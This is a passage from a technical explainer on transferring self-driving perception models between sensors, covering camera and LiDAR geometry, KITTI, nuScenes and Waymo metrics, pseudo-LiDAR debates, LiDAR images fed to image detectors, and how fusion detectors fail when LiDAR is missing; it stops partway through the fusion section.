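# Whether self-driving perception models transfer between sensors, such as from camera to LiDAR

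## Cameras, LiDAR and four ways the sensor can change

A self-driving car finds other road users by running neural networks on data from its sensors. Almost all self-driving cars have cameras. Many also have LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and some have radar. Companies disagree about how many of these sensor types a car needs. Tesla uses only cameras, while Waymo and most other makers combine several types (Weißenberg 2026, *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*).

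A perception network learns from examples. Engineers record traffic, pay people to mark the cars and pedestrians in the recordings, and adjust the network's parameters until its answers agree with the marks. The recordings come from particular sensors on particular cars, but the hardware can change. The company may buy a newer LiDAR or drop LiDAR to save money, or a cable may come loose while the car is driving. The engineers would like to keep the network they have, or at least the expensive marks, and research on transfer studies whether they can.

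### What each sensor records

A camera records a grid in which every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value but no distance. A point x metres to the right of the camera and z metres ahead of it lands in pixel column u = f·x/z + c, where f is the focal length in pixels and c is the column at the image centre. Doubling both x and z leaves u unchanged, so a car 20 metres away and a car twice its size 40 metres away produce the same image. A network therefore has to work out the distance from other cues, such as how big cars usually are.

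A LiDAR fires laser pulses and computes the distance to whatever reflects them. The common spinning type stacks several lasers at fixed vertical angles and turns them around an upright axis. Each laser line is called a beam. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes KITTI, a driving dataset from Karlsruhe. KITTI stores each return, or reflected pulse, as x, y and z coordinates and a reflectance value for how strongly the surface sent the light back. The set of returns is called a point cloud. KITTI's 64-beam LiDAR measures distance to within about 2 centimetres and collects roughly 120,000 points per turn.

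These points are sparse at long range. The 64 beams share a vertical field of view of 26.8 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 0.4 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of about 37 centimetres at 50 metres. Only four or five beams hit a pedestrian at that distance, while the same pedestrian may cover enough pixels in the camera image to show a coat and a face. *Forging Spatial Intelligence* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) notes that cameras give dense information about what things are but perform worse in bad light and bad weather, while LiDAR gives precise geometry in any light but little information about what an object is.

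Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, but its returns are sparser than LiDAR's and locate objects less precisely (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). It usually works better than cameras and LiDAR in fog and snow (Sathyam and Li, 2025, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*).

A network built for one of these formats usually cannot process the other at all. The first layer of an image network slides small filters across a full grid and requires three numbers in every cell. A point cloud is a list whose length varies from scan to scan, and points next to each other in the list may not be close together in space, so the filters have no grid to slide over. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2018) describes a LiDAR detector that first sorts the points into small 3D cells, or voxels. An image pixel has no distance, so the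 detector cannot assign it to a voxel and will not run on an image.

Waymo's LiDAR data is a partial exception. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) release it in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* as range images, with one row per vertical angle and one column per compass direction. Each cell holds a distance, an intensity and a measure of how stretched the returning pulse was, along with some bookkeeping data. An image network could take in these three measurements in place of the three colour channels, but filters tuned to red, green and blue would then be receiving quantities such as distance in metres.

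A model can only transfer from camera to LiDAR if something first converts the two kinds of data to a common form. One way is to estimate a depth for every pixel in the camera images and use it to compute a point cloud, called pseudo-LiDAR. Another is the bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid around the car on which a network places features from any sensor. LiDAR points are easy to place because each one carries its own coordinates. Camera features take more work. Sathyam and Li describe BEVFormer, a network in which each grid cell has a learned query that gathers relevant features from all the camera images. The rest of the network can then have the same shape for both sensors. The contents of a cell may still look different when they come from a camera than when they come from a LiDAR, and much of the research depends on whether they do.

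### Three datasets

Most of the experiments use one or more of three public datasets. Geiger and colleagues recorded KITTI from a VW estate car in 2011. Its detection benchmark has 7,481 training scans and 7,518 test scans with matching images, according to KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* page. nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset followed in 2019, each with about a thousand 20-second scenes. Sun and colleagues labelled ten frames per second in Waymo, compared with two in nuScenes, so Waymo has some 230,000 labelled LiDAR frames and nuScenes has about 40,000.

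| Dataset | Recorded in | Cameras | LiDAR | Radar | LiDAR points per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 4, facing forwards | one, 64 beams | none | about 120,000 |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 6, all round | one, 32 beams | 5 | about 34,000 |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5, front and sides | one on top, four short-range | none | about 177,000 |

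KITTI has labels only for objects in front of the car. Waymo's cameras do not cover the area behind the car, so a camera-only model cannot detect a cyclist there. A nuScenes frame has about a fifth as many LiDAR points as a Waymo frame. Moving a model from one dataset to another changes the country, weather, typical car size and labelling rules as well as the LiDAR, so a drop in its score reflects all of these changes.

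Comparing sensors is much cleaner within a single dataset. Caesar and colleagues trigger each nuScenes camera as the LiDAR sweeps across the middle of the camera's view, so camera and LiDAR models can be tested on the same moments. The ground-truth labels still favour the range sensors, because annotators label an object only if at least one LiDAR or radar point falls on it. nuScenes remains in regular use after seven years. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), for example, reports results on the 6,019 labelled frames of the nuScenes validation set.

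### What the scores mean

Nearly all of these experiments test 3D object detection, in which a model finds each road user and predicts its class, position, size and heading. Waymo's labels represent position, size and heading as a box defined by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading angle. A detector also gives each predicted box a confidence score.

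To score a detector, researchers first decide which of its boxes match a real object. They then lower the confidence threshold step by step and track precision, the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall, the share of real objects found. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean AP over the classes. Higher is better for both, and papers usually report them on a scale of 0 to 100.

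How a benchmark defines a match strongly affects how cameras compare with LiDAR. KITTI uses overlap, the volume that the predicted and real boxes share divided by the volume they cover together, and requires at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. If a detector places the box for a four-metre car 0.8 metres too far away but gets everything else right, the boxes share 3.2 metres of length out of 4.8. The overlap is 0.67, so the detection fails. Camera models make this kind of mistake. nuScenes instead counts a match when the two centres lie within a set distance on the ground, and averages AP over thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The same box passes three of the four. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule partly because a small position error can leave a pedestrian's narrow box with no overlap at all, which makes it impossible to rank camera methods.

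nuScenes adds a second figure, the nuScenes detection score:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers five average errors of the matched boxes: position in metres, size, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. An error of 1 or more adds nothing to the score. Caesar and colleagues report that PointPillars, a fast LiDAR detector, had an mAP of 0.305 and errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37. The five bracketed terms, each 1 minus an error, add up to 3.00, and five times the mAP is 1.525. A tenth of the total is 0.4525, which is an NDS of 45.3 on the usual 100-point scale.

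MonoDIS, one of the best camera detectors of 2019, had an mAP of 30.4, practically the same as the 30.5 of the LiDAR model PointPillars. Its NDS was only 38.4, because it placed objects less exactly and misjudged speed by 1.55 metres per second, an error large enough to score zero for speed in the NDS. MonoDIS did better on bicycles, which are thin and return few laser points, with an AP of 24.5 against 1.1 for PointPillars, but worse on cars, with 47.8 against 68.4. The best LiDAR entry that year reached an mAP of 52.8, so the camera model's mAP was level with LiDAR or 22 points behind, depending on the LiDAR model used for comparison.

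Waymo matches predicted boxes to labelled ones by overlap for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and also reports APH, a variant of AP that gives less credit for a box with the wrong heading. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* page records that KITTI switched from 11 sampled recall positions to 40 in October 2019, so its older scores are not comparable with its newer ones. An mAP of 50 on one dataset is also not comparable with an mAP of 50 on another.

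### Four things that people call transfer

Papers and engineers use "transfer" to describe at least four situations, and a positive result in one is often repeated as if it applied to another.

The hardest change is in modality, the type of sensor data, because the network has never trained on anything like the new data. For example, a model trained on LiDAR may have to work on camera images, or the other way round. The usual reason is cost. A company may own years of labelled LiDAR recordings but want to sell a car without LiDAR.

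A change of device is milder in principle. The model trains on one LiDAR and runs on another, because a supplier retires a product or a better one comes out. There is no standard LiDAR, and the datasets that Wang and colleagues list include units with 16 to 128 beams. Vehicles of different shapes cause the same problem. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), of the self-driving company TIER IV, study a robotaxi and a robobus in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*. The taxi has a main LiDAR on the roof. A roof sensor on a tall, box-shaped bus would miss much of what is close to its sides and rear, so the bus has its LiDARs at the front, rear and front corners.

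A sensor can also stop working after training. A model trained on cameras and LiDAR together (sensor fusion) might receive only camera images because a connector breaks. Its training included camera images, but always alongside LiDAR data, unless its developers randomly removed one sensor during training (modality dropout). A sensor can also degrade but keep sending data, which is a different problem from losing the data entirely. Sathyam and Li point out that fog and snow leave a LiDAR with sparse or noisy points.

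In the last situation, training uses a sensor that the customer's car will never carry. A maker may run a few hundred recording cars with LiDAR and sell many more customer cars with only cameras. In distillation, a LiDAR model acts as the teacher, and a camera model trains to imitate its outputs or internal features. Sathyam and Li name cheaper sensor sets as one benefit. On the road, the camera model runs on the kind of images it trained on. A strong result is therefore evidence that LiDAR makes a useful teacher, but not that a LiDAR model can run on camera images, though "LiDAR-to-camera transfer" describes both.

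### Splitting the drop in two

When a model moves to another sensor and its score falls, part of the fall may have nothing to do with the move. Write S(X,Y) for the score of a model that trained on sensor X and took its test on sensor Y. Let A be the old sensor and B the new one. Then

S(A,A) − S(A,B) = [S(A,A) − S(B,B)] + [S(B,B) − S(A,B)]

The equation holds because the right-hand side subtracts S(B,B) and adds it back. S(B,B) is the score of a native model, one trained on the same sensor it runs on. The first bracket is the sensor gap, the difference between the scores of the two sensors' native models. The second bracket is the transfer loss, how far the imported model scores below the native one on the new sensor.

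Suppose a LiDAR model scores 60 on LiDAR and 5 after being adapted to cameras, while a native camera model scores 35. The raw drop is 55 points. Better transfer can remove only 30 of them, the transfer loss, because a model that matched the native camera model would still score 35. The remaining 25 points are the sensor gap, and closing it takes a better camera or a better way of training on camera data.

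Splitting the drop into a sensor gap and a transfer loss can also reveal a loss that the raw drop understates. Tanaka and colleagues' robotaxi model scored an mAP of 58.6 on the taxi and 53.1 on the bus, a drop of 5.5. The bus's native model scored 62.0, so the sensor gap is −3.4, in the bus's favour, and the transfer loss is 8.9. The two test sets are different recordings, so the −3.4 reflects easier or harder streets as well as different LiDARs. The 8.9 avoids this problem because both models were tested on the same bus recordings.

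The term transfer loss comes from work on text. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, trained classifiers on reviews of one kind of product and tested them on another. They defined the transfer loss as the error of the imported classifier minus the error of a baseline trained on the target product. Detection is measured in scores rather than errors, so the order of subtraction is reversed. Papers on driving, such as *MUSDA* (2026), more often speak of a "source only" model and an "oracle", which is another name for the native model.

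The transfer loss is a fair measure only if the native model is well trained. If the camera model in the invented example were poorly trained and scored only 20, the loss would shrink from 30 to 15 without any improvement in the imported model. The loss can also be negative, which means the second sensor helped. For example, a camera model trained with a LiDAR teacher may well beat one trained alone.

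Engineers and researchers hold four views on how to get a working model onto a new sensor: convert one sensor's data into the other's format, train one model on both, use one sensor's model to train the other's, or keep a separate model for each. They disagree on whether a LiDAR model works with a different LiDAR, whether training on many sensors prepares a model for one it wasn't trained on, and whether training a model to handle a missing sensor also helps when the sensor is present but damaged.

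## The case for converting one sensor's data into another's format

Supporters of conversion think that much of the performance gap between camera and LiDAR detectors comes from how engineers represent the data, and less from what the sensors can measure. If they are right, a company that wants to drop LiDAR can convert its camera images to pseudo-LiDAR and run the kind of detector it already uses. Wang, Chao and colleagues (2018) made the strongest version of this case in *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation*. They attributed most of the gap between stereo cameras and LiDAR to a poor choice of representation, rather than to inaccurate depth, which other researchers had blamed.

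The argument for converting a camera's depth map into a LiDAR-style point cloud concerns the filters in image networks. These networks apply the same filters everywhere in the picture, which assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern has the same size wherever it appears. A depth map breaks both assumptions. Two adjacent pixels at the edge of a parked van may show points 3 metres and 40 metres away, and a patch that covers the wing mirror of a near car can cover the whole of a distant one. When the point cloud is viewed from above, a car is the same length at any distance, and points that are close together in the grid are close together in the street.

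"Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation" illustrates the problem with applying image filters to depth maps. It blurs a depth map with a single 11-by-11-pixel averaging filter and then converts the result to points, which smears the cars far beyond their real length. The paper notes that a trained network would learn better filters than a plain average, so the picture shows only what can go wrong.

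### From two images to a point cloud

The conversion follows from the camera equation u = f·x/z + c. Take two cameras side by side, b metres apart, which is called a stereo pair. A point x metres to the right of the left camera is x − b metres to the right of the right camera. It lands in column f·x/z + c of the left image and column f·(x − b)/z + c of the right image. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the disparity Y, the number of pixels by which the point shifts between the two images:

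Y = f·b/z

Solving for depth gives D = f·b/Y. A stereo network estimates Y for each pixel by matching the left image against the right. The camera equation, rearranged, then gives the other two coordinates of a pixel in column u and row v:

z = D, x = (u − c)·z/f, y = (v − c′)·z/f

Here c′ is the row at the image centre. KITTI's colour cameras have a focal length of about 721 pixels and are about 0.54 metres apart, so f·b is about 389. A pixel 100 columns right of the centre with a disparity of 38.9 pixels is 10 metres ahead and 1.4 metres to the right. Repeating this for every pixel produces a cloud of about 400,000 points. With only one camera there is no disparity, so a network must estimate depth from the scene's appearance, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

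Wang, Chao and colleagues then made the point cloud look more like a LiDAR scan. They deleted points more than a metre above the height of the LiDAR, where a real scan has few returns. They also set every point's reflectance to 1.0, because a camera does not measure reflectance.

Small errors in disparity become large errors in depth when the object is far away. At 10 metres, a disparity one pixel too small moves the point to 10.3 metres. At 50 metres the disparity is only 7.8 pixels, and the same one-pixel error moves the point to 57 metres. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance:

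error in D ≈ (D² / f·b) × error in Y

KITTI's overlap rule for cars allows a shift of about 0.7 metres along a four-metre car if the predicted box is otherwise correct. A stereo network's disparity estimate can be off by nearly three pixels at 10 metres and stay within that limit, but at 50 metres it has to be accurate to about a ninth of a pixel.

### The same depth in two formats

To test their claim, Wang, Chao and colleagues gave a detector, AVOD, the same depth estimates in two formats. AVOD normally combines a top-down view of LiDAR points with the camera image. For the image version, they removed the top-down branch and supplied the depth as five extra image channels, including the x, y and z position of each pixel. For the pseudo-LiDAR version, they kept the top-down branch and fed it points computed from the depth estimates. They also tried a second detector, Frustum PointNet, which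 first finds an object in the image and then examines the points in the cone of space behind it.

The scores below are average precision (AP) for cars on KITTI's validation images at the strict overlap threshold of 0.7. They cover the "moderate" difficulty level, which leaves out the smallest and most hidden cars and which KITTI uses to rank methods on its official leaderboard.

| Input | AVOD | Frustum PointNet |
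|---|---|---|
| Two cameras, depth as image channels | 6.6 | not tested |
| One camera, pseudo-LiDAR | 17.2 | 18.5 |
| Two cameras, pseudo-LiDAR | 45.3 | 39.8 |
| Real LiDAR plus camera image | 73.5 | 68.8 |

Changing the format closed 39 points of the 67-point gap between AVOD's image version and real LiDAR. At the looser overlap threshold of 0.5, stereo pseudo-LiDAR scored 76.4 and real LiDAR scored 89.2, so the computed points usually put a car in about the right place but often not precisely enough for the stricter threshold. Results were worse for smaller road users. Even at an overlap of 0.5, Frustum PointNet with pseudo-LiDAR scored 27.4 on pedestrians and 25.2 on cyclists, about half of its scores with real LiDAR.

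Wang, Chao and colleagues trained both detectors from scratch on pseudo-LiDAR. They reused the design of the LiDAR detectors but not the parameters learned from LiDAR recordings, so the transfer loss from running a LiDAR-trained model on camera data is unknown. The 45.3 is a native score for pseudo-LiDAR, and the 28 points between it and 73.5 are a sensor gap. A company with a good LiDAR detector could conclude from this experiment that its code is worth keeping, but not that its trained network would work on pseudo-LiDAR.

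LiDAR also contributed to the camera result. The released version of PSMNet, the stereo network that estimated the disparities, had been trained on 200 KITTI image pairs, some of which were also in the detection validation set. To avoid the overlap, Wang, Chao and colleagues trained their own version on the 3,712 detection training images, using LiDAR depths as ground truth. AVOD scored 27.4 with the released network and 45.3 with the new one. This 18-point gain came from better depth with no change of format, which is evidence against the claim that depth quality is the lesser cause.

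### What the critics found

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pseudo-LiDAR Representation*, rebuilt the Frustum PointNet version of the pipeline and changed only the arrangement of the data. They computed the same x, y and z for each pixel but kept them as three channels in the image grid and processed them with filters one pixel wide. The two arrangements scored nearly the same. Both scored 18.4 with one camera, and with two cameras the image grid scored 40.1 and the published point version 39.8.

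The tie is not very surprising, because one-pixel filters followed by a maximum over the patch do the same arithmetic as PointNet. A better test of the original argument compares an ordinary 18-layer image network, whose filters do mix neighbouring pixels, with a point network of the same depth. The image network scored 21.3 and the point network 20.5, so filters on an image grid were evidently not a handicap here.

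Ma and colleagues concluded that the benefit of the conversion comes from the change of coordinates. Their full detector, PatchNet, scored 3.5 when it received only the depth of each pixel, 15.7 when it also received the pixel's column and row, and 22.0 when it received x, y and z instead. Converting columns and rows to metres uses the focal length and the image centre, so the network no longer has to infer the camera's geometry.

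Coordinates cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the version of AVOD that scored 6.6 also had x, y and z among its channels. PatchNet also crops each car out of the image with a 2D detector, a network that draws boxes around objects in a picture, and ignores pixels well behind the car, so its filters rarely combine pixels from a car with pixels from a house across the street. The jump from 6.6 to 45.3 probably reflects the weakness of AVOD without its top-down branch more than a weakness of images in general.

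A separate objection is that the one-camera validation scores were inflated. Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020), in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, found that 1,226 of the 3,769 validation images were also in the set commonly used to train the depth networks. A depth network does unusually well on images it has trained on, which raises the detector's score. The one-camera version of the original pipeline scored 13.4 on the validation images and 6.4 on KITTI's separate test set. When Simonelli and colleagues trained a depth network only on images taken at least 200 metres from any detection image, the validation score fell to 9.4, while the test score barely changed, at 6.9.

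Wang, Chao and colleagues had noticed this overlap and presented their single-camera scores only as an upper bound. The overlap does not affect their stereo scores, but AVOD with stereo pseudo-LiDAR still fell from 45.3 on the validation images to 37.2 on the test set, while the LiDAR version fell only from 73.5 to 71.9.

Simonelli and colleagues also measured which kind of error hurts detection most by replacing one part of each predicted box at a time with its true value. Correct depth raised PatchNet's score from 16.2 to 41.9, while correct size or heading each added less than three points. Correct depth also raised the score of MonoDIS, which works directly on the image and never builds a point cloud, from 12.3 to 38.0. Depth error is therefore the main limit in both formats, which is close to the explanation that the pseudo-LiDAR argument was meant to replace.

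In *Is Pseudo-Lidar needed for Monocular 3D Object detection?*, Park, Ambruș and colleagues (2021) at the Toyota Research Institute trained a detector to learn about depth without converting it into points, as pseudo-LiDAR does. They first trained a network to predict depth on about 15 million driving images, using LiDAR measurements as the correct answers, and then trained the same network to output 3D boxes. The car therefore doesn't need LiDAR on the road. Their detector, DD3D, scored 16.3 for cars at the moderate difficulty level on KITTI's test set, compared with 13.3 for the previous best one-camera method. Park and colleagues argue that pseudo-LiDAR pipelines tend to overfit to the particular errors of their depth networks.

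On nuScenes, *DETR3D* (2021) compares a direct camera detector with a pseudo-LiDAR pipeline that combines a pretrained depth network with CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector. The pipeline did significantly worse, and the paper suggests this is because depth errors compound in the detector. *DETR3D* proposes the competing method, so its pseudo-LiDAR baseline may not have received the same care. *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2020) addresses the compounding problem by making the conversion step differentiable, so the detector's errors can correct the depth network during training. This keeps the point cloud but gives up some of the appeal of combining off-the-shelf depth networks and detectors.

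Better depth networks have not made the one-camera version competitive so far. Ajadalu (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Depth Backbones and Semantic Cues*, combined newer depth networks with PointRCNN, a standard LiDAR detector, and retrained the detector for each one. The best combination used NeWCRFs, a depth network that specialises in driving scenes, and scored 10.5 for cars of moderate difficulty on KITTI's validation images. MonoDTR, a dedicated one-camera detector from 2022, scores 18.6 on the same images. Depth Anything V2, which learned from large and varied image collections, did slightly worse than NeWCRFs, at 9.8. Putting each pixel's brightness in the channel that normally holds reflectance added less than a point.

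Most of the difference between 10.5 and 45.3 comes from the second camera. Ajadalu, Simonelli and Park also report KITTI's newer AP, while Wang, Chao and colleagues used the older one. The lower score therefore does not mean that the method got worse.

### Running a LiDAR detector on estimated depth

The retrained detectors don't show whether a detector trained on measured depth would work on estimated depth with no further training (zero-shot). Some early evidence was mildly discouraging. In *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud*, Weng and Kitani (2019) started their training from a Frustum PointNet pretrained on real LiDAR, expecting a head start, but the results were slightly worse than when they started from random parameters. They suspected that the network had fitted LiDAR points too closely to adapt.

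Naeem, Dey and colleagues (2026) tested such a conversion directly in *Geometry Beats Estimated Depth*, though in warehouses and not on roads. The task, from the AI City Challenge, was to find and track people, forklifts and robots with several fixed cameras. The training data came mostly from simulation and included depth maps, but the test data had only colour images. Naeem and colleagues trained a point-cloud detector, V-DETR, on clouds built from the supplied depth maps, then ran it on clouds built from depth that other networks had estimated from the images.

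V-DETR on estimated depth scored 0.12 on HOTA, a tracking measure from 0 to 100 that combines finding objects, placing them and following them over time. An alternative that used no depth estimates scored 13.0. It found objects in each image and projected the bottom edge of each object's bounding box onto the warehouse floor, using the camera calibration to locate the floor. On the part of HOTA that covers placement, the alternative scored 51.6 and V-DETR scored 9.2.

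The cause was mostly geometric. Depths from one network, D4RT, were too small by a factor of about 4.3. After rescaling, the point clouds from different cameras still disagreed. Naeem and colleagues checked this by counting points near the floor. With the supplied depth, 39% of the points were within 0.3 metres of the floor and none were below it. With rescaled D4RT depth, 20% were near the floor and another 20% were below it.

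This is a bad result for conversion, but the detector moved both from supplied to estimated depth and from simulated scenes to a partly real test set. Warehouse cameras share much of their view, so disagreement between them probably does more harm than it would on a car, whose cameras overlap only at the edges. An error in scale, though, would do just as much harm on a road. There is also no native score to compare with. When Naeem and colleagues continued training V-DETR on estimated depth, they got no usable detections within their computing budget, so perhaps no detector could have found much in those point clouds.

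The opposite swap, giving measured depth to a camera model, made almost no difference on driving data in one test. *WildDet3D* (2026) describes an image-based detector that can also take a depth map. The detector was trained on Omni3D, a mixed collection of 3D datasets, and tested without further training on Argoverse 2, a driving dataset. Its score, a composite similar to NDS, was 40.3 without measured depth and 40.4 with it. On indoor scenes the gain was larger, from 48.9 to 50.2. *WildDet3D* attributes the small outdoor gain to the model's own depth estimates, which were already good outdoors. A detector that has learned to rely on images may also make little use of better depth.

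A pipeline can avoid the mismatch by not using a trained 3D detector. *Just Add Geometry* (2025) takes class labels from a 2D detector and constructs 3D boxes without any training, so its driving pipeline can replace LiDAR with estimated depth and keep every other step. Ajadalu tried a rough version of the idea, fitting boxes to clusters of pseudo-LiDAR points by fixed rules. Rules of this sort lose most of the accuracy. Even with perfect 2D boxes, Ajadalu's method scored 0.28 at the strict overlap threshold, while a trained detector on the same kind of points scored 10.5.

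### Running image networks on LiDAR pictures

Converting LiDAR data to images has worked better. Some LiDARs record several images at once, each laid out like Waymo's range images. One stores distance, and another stores the strength of the returning light and looks much like a black-and-white photograph.

In *General-Purpose Deep Learning Detection and Segmentation Models*, Yu, Salimpour and colleagues (2023), of the University of Turku, tested four ordinary 2D image detectors on these pictures without retraining the detectors: Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, YOLOv5 and YOLOx. The detectors did badly at first because the LiDAR pictures were 2,048 pixels wide but only 64 or 128 high, so the researchers smoothed out the noise and resized each picture to 1,000 by 300 pixels.

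After that, the four networks found 81% to 89% of the cars outdoors. They found 49% to 63% of the people outdoors and more than 80% of the people indoors. Detection rates for bicycles varied widely, from 14% to 64%. This is zero-shot transfer from camera to LiDAR, by networks that were not developed with LiDAR in mind.

The test was small. Outdoors it included 37 cars, 103 people and 14 bicycles, so detecting or missing one bicycle changes the bicycle result by about seven percentage points. The networks also drew 2D boxes, which are much easier than the 3D boxes of the driving benchmarks. Every pixel in a LiDAR image has a measured distance, so a car could in principle work out where the object in a 2D box is, but Yu and colleagues did not test that step. They also did not train a detector on LiDAR images for comparison, so it is unclear how much accuracy the networks lost when moved from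 camera images to LiDAR.

The good results also depended on using LiDAR images of signal strength. Images of distance, reflectivity and background near-infrared light did not work as well without further processing. A plausible reason is that signal-strength images share edges, shading and texture with photographs, while distance images do not. The networks may have transferred because this one kind of LiDAR data resembles the photographs they were trained on.

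Other projects have trained networks on LiDAR pictures. *LiCAR* (2025) describes YOLO-family networks trained on pictures that combine three LiDAR channels, which reached almost 90% in detecting cars. At the University of Tartu, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) trained networks to steer a car from LiDAR pictures in *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*. Yu and colleagues cite it for the finding that such pictures barely change with the seasons, so that an unpaved road looks much the same in summer and under snow. Both projects support the idea that image networks can learn from LiDAR data, but neither ran a camera-trained network on LiDAR, so they don't show whether one would transfer. The percentages in *LiCAR* and the Turku study are similar, but they come from different recordings and measures.

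### Generating LiDAR and eight cameras from one dashcam

Depth estimation converts only what the camera saw, but a Waymo model described in *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) generates the complete recording a Waymo car would have made. It turns ordinary video from a single camera, such as a dashcam or a phone, into video from eight cameras around the car plus LiDAR scans.

The reason to convert one sensor's data into another's format is to get more examples of rare events. Waymo's own cars seldom experience crashes and near misses, but the internet has plenty of footage of them. That footage cannot go into Waymo's software as it is, because the software is built for data from Waymo's sensors.

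To train a converter, engineers would like paired recordings of the same moment, one from a dashcam and one from a Waymo car, but no large collection of such pairs exists. Wang, Sun and colleagues created pairs from Waymo's recordings. They reconstructed about 100,000 ten-second scenes in 3D with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. In each reconstructed scene they placed a virtual dashcam, with a focal length, lens distortion and mounting position drawn from the range of real products, and rendered what it would have seen. Each pair consists of the artificial dashcam video and the real sensor recording of the same seconds.

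The converter is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a realistic result remains. It takes the dashcam video as one of nine camera views and generates the other eight. For the LiDAR, it generates a range image like those in Waymo's public dataset, with a value in each cell that marks whether there was a return. The image and LiDAR parts of the network exchange information at every stage, so that a truck in the generated pictures also appears in the generated points. For video, the model generates each moment from the dashcam frame and its own previous output. To keep errors from building up, Wang, Sun and colleagues included the model's own imperfect output in the training data.

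The Sensor2Sensor paper tests its model on 1,000 three-second sequences from a camera on the front-left bumper of a Waymo car, whose other sensors recorded the same scenes. It compares the generated LiDAR with the real scan by Chamfer distance, which finds the nearest neighbour of each point in the other cloud and averages the distances, so lower is better. Sensor2Sensor scored 8.68, and X-Drive, an earlier generator adapted to the task, scored 10.02. Real dashcam footage has no true LiDAR recording for comparison, so 26 people ranked the outputs of three models by realism and by agreement with the input. They ranked Sensor2Sensor's LiDAR first in 68% of the dashcam cases and 58% of the internet videos.

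An engineer cannot judge from a 13% improvement over an adapted rival method whether the generated points are good enough. Chamfer distance averages over the whole scene, and most of a scene is road, walls and trees. A pedestrian 50 metres away accounts for a few dozen points at most, so a generator could leave the pedestrian out and hardly change its score. People judging realism might not notice the omission.

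Wang, Sun and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on real LiDAR finds the same objects in generated LiDAR without retraining, and they describe its results on real and generated scans as comparable. They ran the same kind of test on a network that labels image pixels. The detector test comes closer than the warehouse study to answering whether a driving model trained on LiDAR can work from camera input. However, they show the outcome only as example pictures and report no AP for either kind of scan. The bumper-camera sequences include real LiDAR from the same moments, so Waymo could measure the difference directly. Until someone does, the pictures show that the detector can work on generated scans, but not how often it does.

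Generated scans also have a problem that a higher score would not fix, because no sensor measured their points. A laser pulse reflects off an overturned trailer even if no one has ever recorded one. A depth network has to recognise enough of the scene to judge the trailer's distance, and if glare has washed the trailer out of the image, converting the image to LiDAR format will not recover it. Sensor2Sensor also has to fill in whatever the dashcam did not film, so a cyclist it generates behind the car may or may not have been there. An invented cyclist is acceptable for testing software on varied and realistic traffic, because the software only has to respond properly to the scene it receives, but a car on the road needs accurate information about whether a cyclist is there.

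## The case for training on both sensors

Engineers can train a single network on camera images and LiDAR points together, rather than converting data from one format to another, and hope that it will work with whichever is available. Ordinary training does not produce such a network. Kaicheng Yu and colleagues (2022) found this in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* when they tested three fusion detectors, PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion, on data with every LiDAR point deleted and the camera images unchanged.

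With both sensors, the three fusion detectors had mAPs of 46.9, 61.0 and 66.9 on nuScenes. Without LiDAR, all three scored 0 on both nuScenes and Waymo. The images still contained plenty of usable information, since DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.9 on the same nuScenes scenes. A car using one of these fusion detectors would have found nothing once its LiDAR failed, while a cheaper car with only cameras would still have found many of the objects around it.

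Losing cameras did less harm. When Kaicheng Yu and colleagues kept only the front one of the six cameras, TransFusion fell from 66.9 to 64.4 and PointAugmenting from 46.9 to 31.6. MVX-Net, which relied much more on its cameras, fell from 61.0 to 17.5.

Under the benchmark's standard, a fusion model that loses a sensor should do no worse than a model built for the remaining sensor alone. This means its transfer loss on the remaining sensor should be zero or less. Kaicheng Yu and colleagues argue that if fusion models cannot meet this standard, engineers should go back to using a separate network for each sensor and merging the detected boxes afterwards.

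### Why fusion models fail without LiDAR

TransFusion picks likely object positions from the LiDAR features and then uses the images to refine them, as Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cross Modal Transformer*. It fails without LiDAR because it has no positions to refine. PointAugmenting and MVX-Net attach image features to individual LiDAR points, so with an empty point cloud the image features have nothing to attach to.

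Other detectors combine camera and LiDAR features in a bird's-eye view. Two of them, both from 2022, are named BEVFusion, one by Tingting Liang and colleagues and the other by Zhijian Liu and colleagues. Each computes a grid of features for each sensor, then joins the two sets of channels end to end in every cell. The next layer requires a fixed number of channels, so if LiDAR is missing, engineers fill its channels with zeros.

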